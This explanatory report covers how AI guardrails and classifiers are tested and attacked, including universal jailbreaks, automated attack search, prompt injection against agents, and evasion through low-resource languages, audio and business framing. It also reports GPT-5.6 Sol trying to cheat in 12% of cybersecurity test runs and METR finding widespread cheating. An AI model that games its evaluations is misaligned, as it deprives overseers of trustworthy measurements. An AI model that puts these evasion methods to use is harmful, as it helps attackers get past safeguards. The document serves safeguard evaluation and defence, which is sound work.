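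None of these controls applies once a model's weights are public, but guardrails on a closed model can affect what an open one learns. Before releasing GLM 5.3, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading American models by collecting their answers to security problems. Anthropic reports that Fable's guardrails degraded the results until Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which Zhipu's staff judged to have weaker guardrails.

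## How guardrails are tested

The case for layered guardrails depends on how often each layer fails, and developers can only find that out by testing. In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a process with five steps:

1. State what the guardrails must achieve.
2. List the guardrails in the planned system.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
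5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Testers first decide what a guardrail must withstand, because a test result means little without that requirement. A guardrail that an expert needs a day to bypass may be adequate against a teenager but useless against an intelligence service.

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a good example because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers most of the five steps and includes test results unfavorable to the company.

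### Stating the requirement

The AI Security Institute suggests deriving safeguard requirements from a company's existing rules. If a usage policy forbids malicious cyberattacks, for example, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI names three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar attack on international banking. The attackers it considers include mid-tier states, terrorist groups and criminal gangs, which it believes currently lack the skills, staff or money to succeed. It also wants to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets.

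OpenAI's main assumption is that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it worries much less about a jailbreak that works on one request than about a universal one. It also thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. This is a weaker requirement than the institute's sample wording, because a guardrail can take a lot of effort to defeat and still not prevent an attack.

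### Listing the guardrails

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. All three have trained refusals and OpenAI's usual two-stage monitor, a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. Sol and Terra also have probes, which OpenAI calls activation classifiers, that can pause an answer for a further check. OpenAI also reviews accounts that show a pattern of risky use and can restrict or ban them.

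Testers can use the list to judge which results carry over from one product to another. A test of Sol is weak evidence about Luna, which has no activation classifiers. They can also use it to look for layers that might fail together. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that their errors overlap less, and a tester can check whether this worked by attacking both at once.

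### Fixed test sets

The simplest way to test a guardrail is to run it on a fixed set of requests for which the developer already knows the right outcome. To test the GPT-5.6 monitor, OpenAI combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. The monitor caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult examples, so the monitor wouldn't necessarily miss a fifth of harmful cybersecurity traffic in ordinary use. The percentages also don't measure how often it flags harmless conversations.

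Fixed sets of prompts are most useful for comparing versions. With its other guardrails switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts safely, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But it wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless prompts, compared with GPT-5.5's 8.3%. OpenAI reported that the later GPT-6 Astra answered 99.8% of the most serious prompts safely and wrongly refused 2.2% of the harmless ones.

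OpenAI also estimates how a new model will behave in ordinary use by replaying old conversations. It takes ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and counts the violations. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in 100,000 of Sol's answers would break the harassment policy. When it checked the method by replaying GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 itself, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to be useful, but most of the users in these conversations aren't trying to defeat the guardrails.

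The average block rate on a test set reflects how a guardrail performs against an attacker who picks techniques at random, but real attackers drop techniques that fail and reuse ones that work. Suppose a test set applies 100 jailbreak techniques to each of 50 harmful requests, and the guardrail blocks 99% of the 5,000 prompts. The 50 failures might be spread thinly across all the techniques, so that none is reliable, or they might all come from a single technique that works every time. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, anyone who finds that technique could get answers to all 50 requests.

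Developers train their guardrails to stop known attacks, so a test set built from those attacks tends to overstate how well the system resists attacks in general. OpenAI's tests with adaptive, multi-turn attackers partly correct for this, because OpenAI reports the worst case rather than the average. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on these tests, though OpenAI describes the results as "directional rather than definitive".

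### Automated attacks

A program can also search for new attacks by trying one wording and using the system's response to choose the next. OpenAI used methods like this to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 for more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years.

OpenAI then took the best jailbreak it had found and tried it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with the model making hundreds of tool calls. This tested whether the jailbreak got past the guardrails over a long piece of work, and whether it made the model worse at the work.

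| Condition | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the guardrails as first tested | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI strengthened the guardrails | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. That makes it more worrying than the earlier attacks on Claude Opus 4, which sharply lowered that model's science scores. The original guardrails cut the jailbreak's success rate from 83% to 10%, and the rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI had already studied this one attack, so the zero is good evidence that the fix worked but poor evidence of how well the guardrails would stop a new attack.

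Automated search is getting stronger. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trains through self-play. GPT-Red is particularly good at hiding hostile instructions in material that another model reads. But automated search finds only the attacks that it can generate and its grader can detect. In OpenAI's tests GPT-Red controls a single message, while a person can build up an attack over a conversation. Human testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite the 700,000 hours.

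### Expert red-teaming and bounties

Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. OpenAI gave them a version that mirrored the product, along with information that no real attacker would have. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. An attack that got prohibited output on several examples counted as a candidate universal jailbreak, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all the findings before launch.

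Testers are given this kind of extra information because it makes them faster, so an equally skilled outsider would probably need more hours than they do.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search proves much less. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at some constant average rate. If they find none in *T* hours, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about

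3 / *T* per hour

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest published classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but that result is compatible with finding one every 580 hours or so on average. A hundred equally skilled attackers would put in 580 hours in a day. The calculation is crude, since searches get harder as the easy ideas run out, but it suggests how little a clean result can rule out. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. This is more reassuring the longer people looked, and it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

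Bounties attract people with unusual methods, and they can run for as long as the product is on sale. However, participants choose how much effort to put in, so a lack of reports may only mean that the reward is too small or that skilled people dislike the confidentiality terms. For example, participants in Anthropic's bounty on its two-stage cascade missed universal jailbreaks.

### What outside bodies found

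Contractors depend on developers for their fees, so tests by a government body carry extra weight. AISI has run the longest published series of such tests. Xander Davies, who leads some of this work, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported the same result from AISI's review of two years of testing.

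The time needed has risen, though. For some models it went from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, but seven hours is still only about one working day for an expert. Davies credits engineering effort rather than smarter models, because differences in general ability account for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

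AISI tested the cybersecurity guardrails of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the guardrails, but the version it gave AISI for checking had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final setup worked.

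AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's guardrails over several rounds, with AISI attacking them and OpenAI repairing them. AISI could see the exact wording of the policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels. In every round up to launch, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as discovering flaws and writing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

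"Within hours" is no visible improvement on the six hours for GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity guardrails block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The two findings can both be right, because a stricter guardrail blocks more of the traffic that people send without special effort, but a skilled attacker may still find the gap that remains. AISI's access to the policy and labels may also have shortened its search, but nobody has published a test with and without that access, so its effect on the time is unknown.

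### Testing the layers separately

Testers who attack the complete system learn whether all its layers fail together, but when an attack is blocked, they can't tell how many layers were working. OpenAI has therefore let AISI switch off selected guardrails during biosecurity tests to examine individual layers.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why it is useful to test a model with some of its guardrails off. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, ran a benchmark that asks an AI agent to get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full guardrails refused all of these requests. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated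 version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

Tests of the finished product alone would have shown a perfect score throughout, even though one of its layers had almost disappeared. That loss would have mattered when someone got past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and with approved customers, for whom OpenAI switches the classifiers off.

The low refusal rate somewhat exaggerated the danger, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and helped with that instead. SecureBio considers this less risky than direct help, but warns that the methods could also be applied to a dangerous sequence. SecureBio had delivered its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and the model came out less than three weeks later, which left little time to deal with any further unexpected findings.

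### Testing after release

A guardrail that passes its tests before release can stop working later, because attackers discover new techniques and the developer keeps changing the model, classifiers, thresholds and system prompts. For example, OpenAI noticed that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen with GPT-6.2 and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, that this solved part of the problem.

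Developers check for old failures with regression tests, which replay attacks that worked before. OpenAI ran Astra against all the jailbreaks from its previous testing periods and also began a new wave of red-teaming. The new wave is necessary because a regression test has the same limits as any fixed test set. If the test repeats each attack word for word, the guardrail may pass by recognising the wording, while a light paraphrase still works. The test should also include harmless requests, to catch fixes that block ordinary work.

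The developer also has to check that it has shipped the configuration it tested. This is hard because testers often work on versions that deliberately differ from the product. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cybersecurity evaluations use lowered guardrails to measure what the model can do. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports tests with the cybersecurity guardrails switched off entirely, and warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use. Such results are evidence of the model's ability but don't show whether its guardrails work.

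One simple check is to send the same requests to the tested version and the live service and compare the results. The developer would need to record which guardrail acted on each request as well as the final outcome, because the SecureBio case shows that one layer can hide the absence of another. If a layer that used to catch half the requests now catches none, the developer would need to investigate.

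Developers have to reserve expert testers for large changes and rely on automated tests for other updates, though ideally every update would get the full set of tests. OpenAI promised to keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after launch, and to reproduce, fix and retest each jailbreak that people report. Expert testing is harder to repeat. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so a month of red-teaming takes up about half the time between major releases, and smaller updates come more often.

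### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the GPT-5.6 guardrails, and the company's Safety Advisory Group used it in making a recommendation. OpenAI then judged the guardrails sufficient for general release. The public system card summarises the report but omits details that could help attackers. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers also show their justification to relevant outsiders for criticism and publish a version of it, redacted if necessary.

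GPT-5.6 did not meet the institute's sample requirement, because AISI had shown in every round that skilled users could still get prohibited help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's decision makes sense only under the weaker requirement, and OpenAI also relied on arguments about what happens after a jailbreak. It expected attackers to face further barriers, such as account bans. Its tests suggested that the model could not carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target by itself. It also believed that wide access would help defenders more than attackers.

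These arguments are reasonable, but the one about the model's limits later stopped being true. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it strengthened its guardrails in response. A written justification is most useful when it identifies premises that may stop being true, such as limits on what the model can do, so that the developer knows when the argument no longer holds.

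OpenAI also gives no number for the "considerable time and effort" it aims to make attackers spend, so it is hard to say whether six hours is enough or whether 60 would be.

### Turning hours of effort into an estimate of harm

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to supply that number. Working with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, AISI wrote an example safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It follows a hypothetical developer through these steps:

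1. Red-team the guardrails to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them. If testing everything at once is impractical, test the parts and combine the results.
2. Put the estimate into an "uplift model", along with the results of capability tests and threat modelling, to calculate how much misuse the guardrails would deter.
3. Compare the remaining risk with a limit set in advance.
4. Keep updating the estimate after release, for instance with results from a bounty, and strengthen the guardrails or change the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

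A simplified uplift model with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Let

expected extra damage per year = *N* × *a* × *u* × *H*

where *N* is the number of groups that attempt an attack, *a* is the share of them that get past the guardrails before giving up, *u* is how much the model's help raises a group's chance of success, and *H* is the damage from a successful attack. Suppose 1,000 groups try each year, the model adds one percentage point to their chances, and a success costs $50 million. With no guardrails, *a* is 1 and the expected extra damage is $500 million a year.

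Red-teaming helps to estimate *a*. If a jailbreak takes *h* hours to find, and the attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* hours, then

*a* = exp(−*h* / *m*)

The table gives the expected extra damage from impatient attackers, who give up after two hours on average, and from patient ones, who last 40 hours.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Impatient attackers (*m* = 2) | Patient attackers (*m* = 40) |
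|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $460 million | $498 million |
| 7 hours | $15 million | $420 million |
| 70 hours | almost none | $87 million |

If the developer's limit is $100 million a year, no more than 20% of groups may get through. Meeting that limit requires a search time of just over three hours against the impatient attackers and 64 hours against the patient ones.

The same model gives a threshold for when a developer has to act after release. Suppose the attackers are impatient and the search time is seven hours, until somebody publishes a hint that reduces it to one hour. The expected damage rises from $15 million to $303 million a year, which is over the $100 million limit. A repair within a week would keep the extra damage to about $5.5 million. The year's total would stay under the limit even with 15 such weeks, but a single gap left open for four months would push it over.

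### The weakest assumptions

Damage depends heavily on the attackers' patience, which red-teaming doesn't measure. In the table, a seven-hour search time leads to $15 million or $420 million of damage, depending only on *m*. A developer could look at how long banned accounts kept trying, but this would leave out the attackers it didn't catch. It is therefore hard to tell whether AISI's rise from 10 minutes to seven hours stopped nearly all attackers or very few.

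The simplified model also assumes that each group searches alone, but attackers can share what they find. With a seven-hour search time and impatient attackers, about 30 of the 1,000 groups succeed. If each of the 30 has a 5% chance of publishing its method, the chance that at least one does is about 79%. Once a method is published, everyone else needs almost no search time until the developer notices. The initial strength of the guardrails may therefore matter less than how quickly the developer repairs them, which pre-release testing barely examines.

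The hours testers need to break a guardrail may overestimate or underestimate the hours attackers would need. AISI's testers were experts with inside information, so most outsiders would take longer. But a criminal group can put more people on the task, and automated search replaces expert hours with computing power, which anyone can buy.

The value of *u* comes from capability tests, which have become less reliable. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of its cybersecurity test runs. METR, an independent evaluator, detected so much cheating in its software tests that it did not consider its measurement of the model's ability robust. Developers also cannot safely assume that a jailbreak will weaken the model, since OpenAI's best jailbreak lowered Sol's CyberGym score by less than one percentage point.

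Finally, an average hides the rare disasters that these guardrails exist to prevent. Suppose a single state-backed team that never gives up joined the 1,000 groups, and the model raised its chance of causing $20 billion in damage by five percentage points. That team alone would add $1 billion a year to the expected damage, twice what the 1,000 groups would add together without guardrails, and a longer search time wouldn't reduce it. AISI presents its safety case as only one way to manage misuse and mentions hardening critical infrastructure against attack as another. Hardening would reduce the team's chance of success even after it had defeated every guardrail.

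## Whether guardrails hold across circumstances

Most of the tests described so far used typed English requests to a model that its developer controls. People also speak to models, send them pictures, write in other languages such as Swahili, hold conversations that last for hours and run models on their own machines. A guardrail that passes its tests can fail when one of these conditions changes, often because it learned to detect features that happened to accompany harmful requests in its training data.

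### Unfamiliar wording

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable classifiers on 1,445 English prompts. A correct classifier would block 935 of them and pass the other 510. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, including ordinary conversations and jailbreaks that people had used online. Young wrote the other 145, many of which present a harmful aim as routine business or research. Young ran each classifier once on each prompt.

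| Classifier | Harmless prompts passed | Harmful prompts blocked | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.2% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 91.8% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88.0% | 77.1% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94.3% | 44.9% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 89.8% | 44.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
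| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 64.1% | 57.6% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 65.7% | 49.9% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 95.9% | 32.2% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97.3% | 21.8% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 99.4% | 4.5% | not listed | not listed |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy also fell the most on new prompts, by 57.2 percentage points. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2 fell the least, by 6.5 points, but it was right only about half the time on either set of prompts.

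The different mixtures of prompts in the two sets explain some of the drops. The totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a classifier that lets most prompts through scores better on the public set. On harmful prompts alone, the published figures imply that LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked 21% to 22% of the public ones and 19% to 27% of the new ones, so its 26-point drop comes mostly from the mixture. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects worse performance on harmful prompts, since it blocked about 90% of the public ones and about a third of the new ones.

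Young offers two explanations for drops like this. The classifiers may have seen the public prompts in training, or they may depend on openly harmful words, which the new prompts avoid. The results by category fit the second explanation. The ten classifiers together got 96.8% of the business-framed prompts wrong, and even the best detected only a quarter. But there were only 28 such prompts, and some of the labels are debatable. One of Young's examples of a hard prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a defender might well want to know that.

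Young also gave five of the classifiers their instructions in seven different formats. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Young suggests that consistent accuracy across formats may indicate good generalisation, but Qwen3Guard is a counterexample, since it was the most consistent across formats but the worst affected by new prompts.

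Two classifiers sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2 in 11.1%. Developers often build classifiers from chat models, and certain wordings seem to make them respond like chat models again. The user may never see the classifier's answer, but the surrounding software must handle the request without a verdict.

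Young excluded commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing, so the results are weak evidence about the classifiers that protect the largest models. They are still a reason for caution about published benchmark scores.

### Other languages

Developers have much less training data in Yoruba or Khmer than in English. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages that make up more than 1% of the collection, 78.9% in the middle group, and 43.9% in six languages that each make up less than 0.1%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in those six languages.

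One might suppose that the models fail to recognise harm in a language they barely know. To test this, Aziz and colleagues took the average of a model's internal activations on harmful prompts in the well-resourced languages, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction **v**, and any new prompt with activations **h** gets the score

*s* = **h** · **v**

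In most languages, including low-resource ones, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the models did distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

This failure can be partly repaired without retraining. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to reset the cutoff, then strengthened the harm signal for prompts above it and removed it for those below. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. Some prompts still got an answer however much the researchers strengthened the signal.

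Commercial models differ in which languages they are least safe in. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, many of them the same model with different randomness settings. Twenty-two of the 61 were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. It misunderstood the question in only about 2% of its responses, so misunderstanding explains little of that difference. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from earlier research.

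Poor translation of the test prompts explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a particular prompt became in a particular language, though a few severe mistranslations produced misleading results. A developer therefore has to test each language separately, and should do so more than once, because Zhang and colleagues found that answers in poorly resourced languages varied more from one try to the next.

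### Images and speech

Pictures and recordings can carry meaning that a text filter never receives. For example, the same spoken sentence may need a different answer if the speaker sounds like a child. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) cites research in which tone and other non-verbal cues drew restricted answers far more often than text did, because the safety mechanisms had been calibrated on words.

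*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models with direct requests in natural voices, without jailbreaks. Volunteers prepared the requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Some requests had the harmful content spoken by the volunteer, and others had it in text, with only silence or background noise as audio. The models gave unsafe answers to 5.1% of requests in English and 10.0% in the other languages, although plenty of training data exists for all five. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral, an open model. Another 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request, so its low rate slightly overstates how well its guardrails held.

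Savoldi and colleagues found that adding audio raised the rate of problematic answers, even when the audio contained no speech. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that guardrails worked nearly as well in audio as in text for direct requests whose words were themselves harmful. Gemini 3 Pro refused more of these requests as clean audio (92.1%) than as English text (82.5%). But even the strongest model protected private information much less well in audio than in text, so a single figure for "speech safety" would be misleading.

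Few developers publish the results needed to tell whether their guardrails hold across languages. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed 38 speech models and found that 11 came with a safety evaluation that named the languages tested. Only three of those evaluations covered a language besides English.

In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 184,000 samples of text, images, audio and video to study how classifiers judge mixed media. They tested 15 models, eight of which were dedicated guardrails. In one test they replaced the content with a blank image, a silent recording or filler text. In another they combined harmless media with instructions that resembled those in known jailbreaks. The correct verdict in both tests was "safe", but the guardrails often flagged the blank inputs and reacted to the familiar phrasing. They also missed harmful requests whose meaning emerged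 only from a picture and its caption together. A classifier that reacts to familiar phrasing can score well on a set of known attacks without detecting what makes them harmful.

Updates can change such results within months. *0%, 45%, or 99%* found in early 2026 that models handled encoded harmful content more safely in images than in text, but the difference had disappeared when the test was repeated in August. Safety instructions in a system message still protected against harmful content encoded in images on some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but largely failed on others, such as GPT-4o mini.

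### Long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. The following month it began switching sensitive ChatGPT messages to reasoning models, which it expected to follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

Long conversations cause problems for both the model and the filters around it. The model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so it responds partly to its own earlier concessions. Mishra and Chukkapalli (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, point out that most guardrails judge each exchange separately and miss harm that builds up over harmless-looking turns. Their alternative tracks how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether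 the model is becoming more compliant.

Recent measurements of models' own behaviour seem to conflict. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) kept the harmful objective and the general procedure fixed while pressing for an answer over many turns. Models that were safe on the first turn did not reliably stay safe, though the study doesn't attribute this to length alone. In *VoxSafeBench*, sustained role play and logical traps pushed refusal rates on text below 15% for most models. But *ADVERSA* (2026) found no gradual erosion in the frontier models it tested. In conversations that never ended in a jailbreak, the models' responses varied at first and then settled into refusals.

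Much of this conflict may come from which conversations were studied. Conversations that never ended in a jailbreak are likely to show little erosion, because the defences held in them. The type of pressure probably matters too. A model can learn to recognise a repeated demand, whereas a role play changes what each new request appears to mean. The number of turns alone is therefore a poor measure of risk.

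Harm can also build up when nobody is attacking the system. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give the example of a mental-health assistant instructed to recommend professional help when it sees a risk of self-harm. It may fail to do so if the signs accumulate over several turns and none is alarming alone. They add a second model that checks each proposed reply against written limits and the interaction history, and can have the reply rewritten. They have used it for small talk, for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. They don't claim that it always works, since the second model can also misread a situation.

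### Agents that use tools

An agent reads web pages, emails and files while it works, and any of them may contain text an attacker wrote to redirect it. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. Programmers have better defences against the equivalent attack on databases, because a database can keep commands and data apart.

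*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, found that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, though the rate had been falling slowly. The figures came from developers' reports on models released up to the second half of 2025. If the attempts were independent, each would have succeeded only about 7% of the time, so a single trial is a poor measure of the risk to an agent that reads hundreds of documents. OpenAI reported a much better result for GPT-6 Astra, but in its tests the user tried to override higher-priority instructions, so the result may not carry over to text hidden in a document.

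Agents also meet situations that their safety training never covered. Young cites Agent-SafetyBench, a test with 349 simulated environments, on which no agent scored above 60% for safety.

### Different kinds of harm

Trained refusals hold fairly well across subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, possibly through a shared mechanism. The evidence was strong in their main set of prompts and borderline in a second set. The prompts that became unusually hard to handle outside English were concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons, perhaps because these concepts translate less evenly than abstract ones.

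Refusal rates differ by subject. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) tested two audio models and found that they refused requests involving drug abuse, financial crime and privacy violations more often than requests in other categories, possibly because developers had given those subjects more attention in training.

Classifiers seem to carry over less well because they look for what their developers listed. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), image classifiers trained on a fixed set of harmful categories struggle when a new policy adds or redefines one. This happens even with LlavaGuard, which was designed to take account of a written policy. Good results on hate speech are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on weapons. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 did clearly better on its biology test cases than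 on its cybersecurity ones.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's refusals, so it can unintentionally disrupt those refusals. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. Young cites research suggesting that guardrails degrade most when the new training data closely resembles the data used for safety training.

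A company that adapts a model for its own product therefore can't rely on the original developer's test results. If the developer still hosts the adapted model, its classifiers and account checks can catch some of what the model no longer refuses. Open-weight models lack this protection.

### Open weights

Further training easily removes refusals from an open-weight model, so developers have also tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), 6.9-billion-parameter text models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of material related to biological threats. UK AISI, which took part in the work, described filtering as more than ten times as effective against such tampering as defences added later.

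In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on models for biology. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text, and scientists use it to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team, which included AISI researchers, trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using either all the data or all of it except the data from viruses.

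As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses, and filtering made almost no difference for some other families.

The protection was also cheap to undo. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, the models regained almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning the largest model on laboratory data from non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, so a scientist with no interest in viruses could weaken the protection by accident.

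Ten thousand steps is far more than refusal training withstands, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single such run on the 6.9-billion-parameter text model would cost about $50, given suitable data. However, recovery took roughly three to six times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, so filtering might become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

The study measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and there is not yet a good way to infer one from the other. It also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and did not account for the effort of finding the missing data, which is low for proteins because most of the data is public. AISI describes the filter as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". More encouragingly, removing particular virus families mainly affected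 the models' skill with those families, and the models did not make up the loss from what they had learned about others. Restricting access to data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore help protect an open model.

### The decidability theorem

All of this evidence comes from tests, and a guardrail that held up under one change of circumstances may fail under the next. A mathematical proof would avoid this problem by covering every case. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out when a perfect guard is possible.

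In the theorem, a policy is a set *B* of forbidden outputs, each a finite string of symbols. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A perfect guard blocks everything in *B* and passes everything else. The theorem assumes that the language model can produce every finite string. Under that assumption, a perfect guard exists if and only if *B* is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given string is in *B*.

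One direction is easy to prove, because if such an algorithm exists, the guard can run it on each output and block any that are in *B*.

For the other direction, suppose somebody has a perfect guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is in the forbidden set *B*. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so the person must first find a prompt that can produce *w*. A model's output depends on the prompt and on its random choices, and the person can try all combinations of the two in order until one produces *w*. This search must end, because the model can produce every string. The person then gives the guard that prompt and *w*, and the guard blocks exactly when *w* is in *B*. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides *B*, so if no such algorithm exists, no perfect guard can exist.

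Some reasonable policies are undecidable. Take a rule against writing any program that would delete a customer's database. Choose any program *P* and build a second program *Q*, which does two things:

1. It simulates *P* internally, without touching anything outside.
2. If the simulation finishes, it deletes the database.

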